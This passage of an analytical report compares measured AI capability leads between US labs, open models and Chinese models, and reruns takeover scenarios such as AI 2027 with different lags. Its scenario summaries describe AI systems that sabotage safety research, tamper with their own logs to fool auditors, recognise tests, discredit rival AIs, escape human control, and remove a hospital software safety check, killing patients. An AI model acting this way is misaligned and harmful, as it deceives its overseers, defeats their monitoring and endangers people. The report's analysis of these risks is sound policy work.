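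Anthropic's evidence about distillation supports him on this point. But if the United States stopped Chinese companies from copying its models, as Anthropic proposes, the lead would probably grow at first, and China would then depend more on its own research and less on how fast American companies move. A government that slowed development to work on safety would therefore use up the lead sooner.

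*America First* also asks whether the United States could slow down alone. It points out that the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. With a long enough lead, the United States would not need China's consent for a limited slowdown. IFP still recommends preparing for cooperation by using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to get verification measures ready.

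Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, has also made a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead. This is close to Plan C when the lead is long and to Plan D when it is short. A close race could therefore rule out a pause. If three companies were each a month apart and all followed the same rule, none would have a significant lead and none would stop, even if all three thought their models were dangerous.

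In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower AI development, which he hopes would gain a year or two. That is as long as the lead Anthropic thinks export controls could secure by 2028. The United States now leads China by "at least several months", so it could not slow down by a year or two and stay ahead unless China also slowed down.

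## How large the measured leads have been

The length of a lead of "several months" depends on which models are compared and who tests them. Testers measure a difference in scores and then have to convert it into time.

### From test scores to months

A single test is a poor basis for measuring leads. Epoch AI points out that models tend to max out any given test within one to three years, after which its scores no longer separate good models from better ones, so it combines more than 50 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index.

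One way to convert the index into months is to find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.2, on 19 May 2026. The best American score was 150.5 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.4. Qwen3.7-Max was therefore six months behind (own arithmetic).

The alternative is to divide the difference in scores by the speed of progress:

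lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) / (points gained per year)

Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. When Qwen3.7-Max came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3, which was 8.1 points higher. At 15 points a year, that gap equals about six and a half months of progress, close to the lead calculated from the dates.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 167 on the index, and the runner-up scored 165. At a rate of 14 to 15 points a year, that two-point gap amounts to less than two months (own arithmetic).

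I would not read much into a difference of one or two points. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch had announced a one-point lead for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro on its index. In the scores Epoch published afterwards, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift slightly.

When the lag is measured by counting back through the dates, a small difference in score can change it a lot, because the best score rises in steps. If Qwen3.7-Max had scored 0.4 points more, it would have passed Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would have dropped from six months to just over five. The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. An average over many days is more reliable than the lag on any one day.

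### Leads between American companies

The leading model on the index changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Epoch AI found that the new leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model has reached 100. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

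That may well be right, but seven weeks is how long a model stayed at the top, not how far ahead its company was. A company ten months ahead of everyone else could produce the same figure by replacing its own best model every seven weeks, and so could two companies that were never more than a few days apart but took turns in the lead.

OpenAI's leading model has often been replaced by another OpenAI model. Its o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 and its o1 for the next 98, so the company held first place for over six months straight. On Epoch's scores, it also had the best model for nearly all of the year to June 2026. Google led for about three weeks of that year, from Gemini 3 Pro's release until 11 December 2025 (own arithmetic).

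Epoch also counts any higher score as a change at the top, even if the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro took first place from GPT-5 by half a point, or about twelve days of progress.

Measuring the lead requires comparing the companies' models on the same day. The table does this for two dates, using Epoch's scores and a rate of 15 points a year (own calculation). OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.2 Pro on the first date and GPT-5.5 Pro on the second.

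| Company | Model at the end of 2025 | Behind OpenAI | Model at the end of June 2026 | Behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 month | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 months | Claude Fable 5 | 1 week |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 6 months | Grok 4.3 Beta | 10 months |
| Meta | – | – | Muse Spark | 5 months |

*AI 2027* puts "the others" 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. That range fits Anthropic and xAI but not Google, which had been ahead of OpenAI earlier the same month. The lead among US companies was therefore about one month, a third of the scenario's minimum.

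By June 2026 the lead was perhaps even shorter, though the two methods disagree. Claude Fable 5 was only a week behind GPT-5.5 Pro on points, but it came out 47 days later. The difference in scores was tiny because OpenAI had released nothing better in the meantime.

The scenario is right that one company was usually in front, but it got the distance to second place wrong. That distance matters more for control because a close rival can help check the leader. The nearest rival also changed within six months, as Anthropic closed a four-month gap and Google fell back, so a forecast that fixes the order of the companies for two years is likely to get some positions wrong.

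### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so how far these models lag behind the best models shows how soon a capability becomes available to everybody. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found an average lag of four months.

This count is generous to open models. Epoch recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and treats an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. If the open model must instead score higher on the original results, the average lag is six months.

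The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points equal 6.4 months, which agrees with the stricter count. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about as much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (own arithmetic). The same gap can therefore be four months, six months or more than eight, depending on the conversion.

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind as American companies stopped publishing their best methods. So far they are only a few months behind. An earlier Epoch analysis put the average lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and it has since grown by about one month. The best models are still closed, but a lag of a few months gives much less protection than he expected from secrecy.

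He looks less wrong when the lead is measured in capability. Before April 2024, the best score rose by about 8 points a year, so a three-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At today's pace, the same lag means a gap of nearly 4 points (own arithmetic).

### How far behind China is

Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies took the longest, 14 months, to pass GPT-4, which fits the slow catch-up Aschenbrenner noticed in 2024.

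The seven-month estimate for China and the four-month estimate for open models cover different periods, and Epoch's count for China is stricter. It treats two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. The estimates can therefore differ even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight.

When Epoch made the estimate, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On Epoch's later scores, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3 came out. By May, Qwen3.7-Max had reduced the lag to six months.

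The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's published results suggested a lag of only two months, because they put V4 level with models released in February and March.

CAISI fits its results to a statistical model from educational testing, which treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question:

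chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On its published scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time (own calculation).

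The gap varies a lot between tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
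| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

On the mathematics test alone, V4 would have no lag, because both models score close to full marks. CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were not public either, so it was harder for developers to train their models on them. That probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, since the hacking challenges are public and show the widest gap.

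CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. V4 also scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 came out eight and a half months earlier. But another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came out four days before V4 and scored nearly two points higher on that index.

The lag was shorter two months later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber tasks, which test how well a model can attack computer systems, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have put it at most two months behind.

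In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. The same month, it joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months, but the gap was large. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5.

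In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never wrote an attack that let the attacker run code of their choice, while the best American models succeeded in about 20 of 41. The set of tests was small. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

*AI 2027* put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. The measurements closest to that date are for Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, which were each about six months behind when they came out. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed the figure more than a year ahead, from little more than a single pair of models, and it has held up well.

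Still, the scenario could be right about the lag and wrong about its causes. It has China merging its AI companies around DeepCent from mid-2026, but at that time four separate companies (Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) had models within four points of one another. China came within six months of the lead without such a merger.

### Chips suggest a much longer lead

China looks much weaker when measured by computing power. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cited an IFP estimate that in 2026 the United States would produce advanced AI chips equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. Feith was arguing to a Senate committee for stricter export controls.

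If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that ratio corresponds to a lead of 20 to 25 months (own arithmetic). The measured lead was about a quarter to a third as long.

This is partly because Chinese companies also use older, imported, smuggled and rented chips. Feith quotes an independent analysis that estimates smuggling through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

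China would then have had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). This is close to the path in *AI 2027*, which gives China 1.5 million in mid-2025 and three million in mid-2026. But China's share of the world total was probably well below the scenario's 12%, so the rest of the world seems to have built data centres faster than the scenario assumed.

Some of the Chinese models may also have benefited from a gap in American rules. According to Feith, from May 2025 the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could apparently buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that these subsidiaries needed one. If enforcement improves, the lag could grow after mid-2026, but a new data centre takes time to affect the models its owner releases.

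The number of chips a project has may still predict its lead better during a takeoff than it has so far, because a project that automates its research needs chips to run experiments and copies of its AI.

### Released models can hide the real lead

All these estimates compare models that companies have released or shown to testers. If the leader keeps a new model to itself for longer than the follower does, the internal lead is longer than the released lead:

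internal lead = released lead + (leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release)

Suppose the released lead is six months, and the leader holds its models back for four months before release while the follower holds its models back for one. The internal lead is then nine months (6 + 4 − 1). Davidson and colleagues noted that American companies have sometimes waited three or four months. Outsiders don't know how long Chinese companies wait. If they wait just as long, the internal lead is the same as the released lead.

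Anyone who looks only at public models can underestimate what a developer and its partners already have. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In CAISI's tests, it scored 57% on a benchmark for writing software attacks, while Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public at the end of May, scored 38%.

The problem would get worse in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain stops selling its best models in 2027 and uses them for research. Outside testers would then see a short, stable lead while OpenBrain's actual lead grew. A government that relied on public tests could wrongly conclude that the companies could still check one another.

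Epoch AI gives another reason to think open models are further behind than its index suggests. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on CAISI's tests fit this explanation.

### What happens if followers can no longer copy

In distillation, a follower trains its models on the answers of the leader's models. If this explains much of the Chinese progress, the six-month lag applies to a leader that sells access to its models, and the lag could be longer if the leader doesn't sell access.

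Copying of this kind may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain that model's weak results in hacking. This is plausible, because the American companies' public models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a follower can learn only from the answers it gets. A Chinese company could then be close behind in ordinary software work but much further behind in cyberattacks, which matter more in a conflict.

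Theft would have the opposite effect. We can't infer from the measured lags how far behind China would be if it stole a copy of the leader's best model, as it does in *AI 2027*.

### Why six months now need not be six months in a takeoff

The measurements cover a period when people still did or directed most AI research, and the leader and its followers improved at broadly similar speeds. If AI systems take over the research, the leader may speed up before its followers can.

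If the leader doubles its pace from 15 to 30 points a year while a follower six months behind continues at 15, the lag stays at six months for the first half year, because the follower is still reaching scores the leader reached before it sped up. Over that half year, the difference in scores doubles from 7.5 points to 15. The lag then grows by half a month every month (own calculation).

Counting back through the dates would therefore miss the first half-year of the leader's acceleration. Dividing the score difference by the old rate of 15 points a year would overstate the lag, giving twelve months instead of six. But a new disagreement of that size between the two methods, lasting several releases, could be an early sign that the leader had sped up, provided it was still releasing its best models.

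## The same scenarios with shorter and longer leads

Recent measurements put the lead at about one month between the top American companies and about six months over China. The scenarios and plans assume leads ranging from zero to two years, and they differ on who ends up in control.

| Document | Domestic lead | Foreign lead | Evidence for the lead | Who controls the AI at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
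| Armstrong and colleagues | Any size | Not distinguished from domestic | Mathematical model | Not stated |
| Bostrom | Not stated | Months to a few years | Six past technology races | One project if takeoff is fast, several if it is slow |
| Karnofsky | 6 to 24 months over anyone | 6 to 24 months over anyone | Stipulated | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner | Not stated | Two years hoped for, two months feared | Judgement | A US government project, which he proposes |
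| *AI 2027*, race ending | 3 to 9 months in late 2025 | Six months, then two, then three | One pair of models, forecasts of computing power | AI systems |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 3 to 9 months in late 2025, later a merger | Six months, two, none, then a slight lead | As above | A committee of executives and officials |
| Davidson and colleagues | Four months, as an example | Not stated | Simulation | The plotters, if their coup succeeds |
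| Kastner | 3 to 6 months | China behind, no figure | Stipulated | The company's chief executive |
| AI Futures Project, one-month scenario | One month | Over six months, until a theft | How close the companies looked in early 2026 | A US-led government on Earth, with two escaped or disloyal AIs owning most of space |
| Romeo, fast branch | Two months | Not stated | Judgement | AI systems |
| Romeo, slow branch | Does not apply, since China has centralised its effort | China four months ahead | Judgement | Chinese leaders |
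| Anthropic, *2028* | Not stated | 12 to 24 months, or a few months | Comparisons of computing power | Democracies, in the good scenario, with no person or body named |
| *AI 2040* | None, by design | None, by design | Policy proposal | The American and Chinese governments, later AI systems for some decisions |

The table can't isolate the effect of the lead, because the documents also differ on how fast takeoff is and how hard alignment is. Even with the same lead, different parties can end up in control. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when the endings split, and two votes on a committee decide whether humans stay in control. A better test is to keep the dates of one scenario and change only how far behind the follower is.

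### A follower at different distances

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and general superintelligence in December. Suppose a follower makes the same progress a fixed number of months later. The table shows the highest milestone the follower has reached when the committee votes in October and when OpenBrain reaches general superintelligence (own arithmetic, in whole months).

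| Follower's lag | October 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Superhuman researcher | Superintelligent researcher |
| 2 months | Superhuman researcher, just reached | Superhuman researcher |
| 3 months | Superhuman coder | Superhuman researcher |
| 6 months | Superhuman coder | Superhuman coder |
| 9 months | None | Superhuman coder, just reached |
| 12 months | None | None |
| 24 months | None | None |

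*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind, a range that therefore covers very different situations. By December, a rival 3 months behind has AI that outperforms every human AI researcher. A rival 9 months behind has only just automated coding, and had not yet done so when the committee voted. A rival 12 months behind has something like Agent-1 as it was at the end of 2026, which doubled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress but still needed people to manage it.

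The steps also differ greatly in size. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each would take human researchers with no help from AI and no additional chips. Their medians are about 4 years from the coder to the researcher (with a 15% chance that the first coder can already do both jobs), another 19 years to the superintelligent researcher and another 95 years to superintelligence. In December, a follower one month behind OpenBrain would still be 95 years of human research short of it, and a follower nine months behind would be 118 years short (own arithmetic).

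By this measure, the first month of lag sets the follower back far more than the next eight months do. But the 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Using the low end of every interval, the two gaps would be about two and six years. Even then, companies that look even at today's pace could be far apart by the end of takeoff.

### If takeoff is five times slower or faster

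*AI 2027* says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. The takeoff from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, which takes nine months in the scenario, would then take between 1.8 and 45 months. The next table, calculated for this report, lengthens or shortens all the steps by the same factor and shows what AI the follower has when the leader reaches superintelligence.

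| Follower's lag | Takeoff of 1.8 months | Takeoff of 9 months | Takeoff of 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Superhuman coder | Superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher |
| 2 months | None | Superhuman researcher | Superintelligent researcher |
| 3 months | None | Superhuman researcher | Superintelligent researcher |
| 6 months | None | Superhuman coder | Superhuman researcher |
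| 9 months | None | Superhuman coder, just reached | Superhuman researcher |
| 12 months | None | None | Superhuman researcher |
| 24 months | None | None | Superhuman coder |

When the leader finishes a 45-month takeoff, a follower nine months behind is already well past the superhuman researcher stage. If the takeoff lasts only 1.8 months, a follower two months behind is still about six days away from a superhuman coder when the leader finishes.

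Bostrom compared the lead with the length of takeoff, and the result here depends on the same comparison, so a lead of six months means little unless we know how long takeoff lasts. If the lead is less than a ninth of the takeoff, the follower has a superintelligent researcher when the leader finishes. If it is between one ninth and four ninths, the follower has a superhuman researcher, and if it is between four ninths and the full length, the follower has a superhuman coder.

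Nobody knows how fast the takeoff would be. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario. A follower nine months behind would then be where the leader was in July 2027, their median date for the superhuman researcher. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The 1.8-month case falls just outside it, and the group has since lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs because developers need time to train models that use the new software. The interval also includes takeoffs far longer than 45 months.

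People could also choose to go slowly, as Thomas Larsen told Axios they should. If the steps from coder to superintelligence took ten years in total, with each step taking the same share of the time, even a follower two years behind would have a superhuman researcher when the leader reached superintelligence (own arithmetic).

A later start matters much less. Both tables stay the same if every date moves by the same amount, for example to match the later forecasts of AI Futures Project's newer model. The one-month scenario's author also expects the story to depend more on the speed of takeoff than on the year it begins.

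All these reruns assume that the lead stays constant, which probably overstates how well the follower keeps up. Suppose the follower moves at only two thirds of the speed the leader had at the same stage. Its lag then grows by a third of a month every month, so a follower two months behind in March 2027 is five months behind in December, when it has a superhuman coder but no superhuman researcher.

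A slow takeoff gives the lag more time to grow. Over 45 months, a nine-month lag grows to 24 months, which leaves the follower with a superhuman coder rather than a superhuman researcher. If the follower is instead a third faster than the leader was, perhaps because it copies the leader, a two-month lag disappears after six months (own arithmetic).

### Which rival limits the leader's caution

Most leaders have at least two rivals to worry about, one at home and one abroad. Expressed in months, and roughly extended to several rivals, the limit on caution in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is

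time for caution = the smallest value of (rival's lag / rival's enmity)

Suppose, for illustration, that enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5 for an American company and 1 for China. In the one-month scenario, the American rivals allow OpenBrain two months of caution (1 / 0.5) and China allows six. In *AI 2027*, if the American rivals are six months behind in October, they allow twelve months, but DeepCent allows only two (own arithmetic).

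OpenBrain has two months in both cases, but getting more time would take different measures. In the one-month scenario, a law that slowed all American companies equally could raise the limit to six months. The same law would add no time in *AI 2027*, because China sets the limit there and American law does not bind China.

### Near parity

The AI Futures Project's one-month scenario has the same dates as *AI 2027* but a different lead, which makes it close to an experiment on the lead's effect. Its author also changed other things, so the lead alone may not explain the different ending.

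*AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises in which people played the companies and governments involved, but it does not report how the exercises turned out when the leading project had a longer or shorter lead.

In the one-month scenario, the close race leads to a working check on the AIs, but only after deaths at a hospital. NeuroMorph releases a powerful model early, the model removes a safety check from the hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Congress then requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for testing. When the president later has OpenBrain's and Elaris's AIs test each other, both companies must hand over their AIs' complete memories and logs.

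A rival's AI would have been little use without that access. Even with access, the evidence was unreliable, because Agent-4 had already tampered with its own logs. Agent-4 also cast doubt on Elara-3, the Elaris model, by pointing to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. The scenario's author thinks an honest AI in such a contest has the truth and human support on its side, while a disloyal one can break laws and cause harm without asking permission. So when the leading projects are nearly level, the government gets a capable second opinion but may not know how to judge it.

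Having more companies at the frontier also means more attempts at alignment. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of building an AI with the intended goals, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%, but the chance that all three did would be under 1% (own arithmetic). A near-parity race therefore raises both the chance of a trustworthy auditor and the chance that someone has a dangerous AI. The attempts would hardly be independent, since companies learn from one another, as Elaris does from NeuroMorph's research.

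We can learn much less from the scenario about whether a company one month ahead can slow down without losing its lead. OpenBrain uses 3% of its computing power for safety, Elaris uses 7%, and NeuroMorph raises its share from 4% to 9% after the deaths. The author explains that he gave little weight to race pressure because OpenBrain used only 3% in *AI 2027* anyway. He therefore largely assumed away the main argument against a close race. Elaris does fall further behind because it keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do.

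Near parity with a foreign rival is more dangerous. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown, even though DeepCent has caught up. Each side can stop the other from winning quickly but can't stop the other's project from becoming unsafe.

Sabotage might widen even a small lead. Between December and February, as OpenBrain regains a slight lead, the slowdown American cyberattacks cause at DeepCent rises from 25% to 40%. If DeepCent would otherwise match OpenBrain's earlier speed, its lag would grow by 0.4 months every month instead of 0.25 (own arithmetic).

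Close foreign competition also seems to make governments merge companies. In both stories, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's pause is using up its lead over China, and in the one-month scenario, China has just overtaken the United States. The domestic leads are quite different, but that affects which company absorbs the others more than whether a merger happens. OpenBrain gets its rivals' computers in *AI 2027* but loses its own in the one-month scenario, where a trustworthy competitor is close behind.

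### Three to nine months

With a gap this long, American rivals would probably have AI good enough to raise suspicions about the leader's system but not to settle them, much as in Kastner's scenario. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is the first to notice that Agent-4 may be sabotaging safety research, but it can't read Agent-4's internal language. Agent-4 also recognises Agent-3's tests, because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. A rival six months behind in October would have AI comparable to an early version of Agent-3, and would have to study Agent-4 from outside the company.

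The rivals can still appeal to the government. Their request for regulation in July comes too late. They might have done better a few months earlier, when OpenBrain was less useful to the government, but they then had less reason to think they had lost.

A lead of this length over a foreign rival makes a large difference to a project's ability to slow down. OpenBrain's detour in the slowdown ending takes about three months, from October to January. A follower less than three months behind can overtake it in that time. If DeepCent had been six months behind, it would have reached OpenBrain's July level by January, and OpenBrain would still have led by three months. With a nine-month lag, OpenBrain would have led by six months. Both leads are this report's own arithmetic, which ignores sabotage and the merger.

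The alignment team could then have had the extra time it asked for in April 2028. The president would also have had less reason to merge the companies, since the merger was meant to protect a lead that the pause was using up. A longer lead over foreign rivals might therefore have kept OpenBrain's domestic competitors independent.

But those competitors would then be a problem for the pause. If the nearest was three months behind and kept going, it would catch up with OpenBrain by January, perhaps with an AI as untrustworthy as Agent-4. The merger solved this by ending the other companies' projects. A rule that applied to every company could solve it without ending them.

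*AI 2027* also shows how a government might behave before its lead is in danger. In February 2027, with China still about six months behind, officials see how good Agent-2 is at hacking, and someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain. Advisers from the technology industry tell the president that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for extra security requirements. After China steals Agent-2, he adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

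A company's long lead over its domestic rivals gives a government another reason to intervene. The White House's worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful could arise even if China had no AI project. A government with that worry would want control of the leading company and would gain little by also taking over the weaker ones.

### Two years or more

A follower two years behind has no comparable AI when the leader finishes, except in a slow takeoff. Its government could check the leader only by other means, such as nuclear weapons, control of factories the leader needs, or an attack on the leader's data centres before the lead becomes decisive. A domestic company two years behind could still go to court or lobby Congress, but its AI could hardly audit the leader's.

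The leader has plenty of time for safety work. It could make eight detours as long as OpenBrain's before a foreign rival two years behind caught up (this report's calculation). Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and only this range of the three could allow that much time without a deal.

If two American companies are a month apart, they still have to slow down together to use that time. A company two years ahead of everybody can slow down without anyone's agreement, but no competitor can force it to.

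A government with such a lead over foreign rivals has little need to pool its companies' chips. It might still merge the companies to prevent theft or to gain control of the technology. If the leading company is also two years ahead of its domestic rivals, they have chips to contribute but few useful methods, so a merger would mostly increase the leader's power.

Theft could quickly turn this situation into near parity. If a follower stole the leader's newest model and, like DeepCent, needed about a month to get it running, a country six months ahead would lose five months of its lead, and a country two years ahead would lose 23 months (own arithmetic). Security therefore matters most to the country with the longest lead.

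However, theft helps a follower only if it can use what it steals. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely take algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project that could use them.

### Conclusions that reverse

The leader can pause unilaterally and still be ahead if its lead is longer than the pause. In *AI 2027* that requires a lead of about three months, because alignment takes OpenBrain about that long. If alignment took two weeks, nearly any lead would be enough, and if it took ten years, no lead in the table would be. Whether the leader can finish alignment and stay ahead therefore depends on the size of its lead only if alignment takes between a few weeks and two years. Much of the disagreement about how valuable a lead is may come from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

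The case for a merger also reverses, because a leader two years ahead of China already has the time that combining chips is meant to regain.

A longer foreign lead can also help preserve checks at home, while a longer domestic lead weakens them. If China falls from two months behind to nine, American companies gain time and can remain independent. If the nearest American company falls that far behind, the leader gains time but loses its best outside auditor. Policies such as export controls mostly affect the foreign lead, while giving chips or government contracts to one national champion would lengthen both.

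### Conclusions that hardly depend on the lead

After a merger, the people inside the merged project control the AI, however large the lead was before. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee has 10 to 20 members. The one-month scenario starts with a much closer race but also ends with an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Allies get limited votes in the one-month scenario, which is a real difference, but the Americans offered those votes to win support against Agent-4.

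The length of the lead also matters little to humans if no AI follows human orders. In the race ending, a two-year lead would have left one disloyal AI in charge instead of two that cooperate. Near parity helps only if at least one of the competing AIs is loyal to humans and people listen to it.

No particular lead makes the leading country willing to stop, either. In *AI 2027*, China's overtures about arms control in August, when it is two months behind, get no further than its later attempts, when it is three months behind and when it is level. In the one-month scenario, the United States signs a treaty while narrowly ahead, after an attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war.

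The ending of the one-month scenario surprised its author by how much it resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In both, a jointly designed AI enforces a treaty, and the United States leads a world government. He had tried two other endings and found problems with them. He had borrowed the treaty AI from *AI 2027*, so he couldn't tell whether the resemblance reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo and Lifland also helped choose the one-month scenario's events, so the two scenarios are weak evidence that the outcome would be the same with any lead.

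One reader of the one-month scenario suggested writing a separate version for each real company that might lead, because the companies have behaved differently so far. Which company leads could matter as much as the length of its lead. In both stories, OpenBrain leads and its leaders ignore warnings. A more careful company with the same one-month lead might have shut down Agent-4 before the president had to order it.
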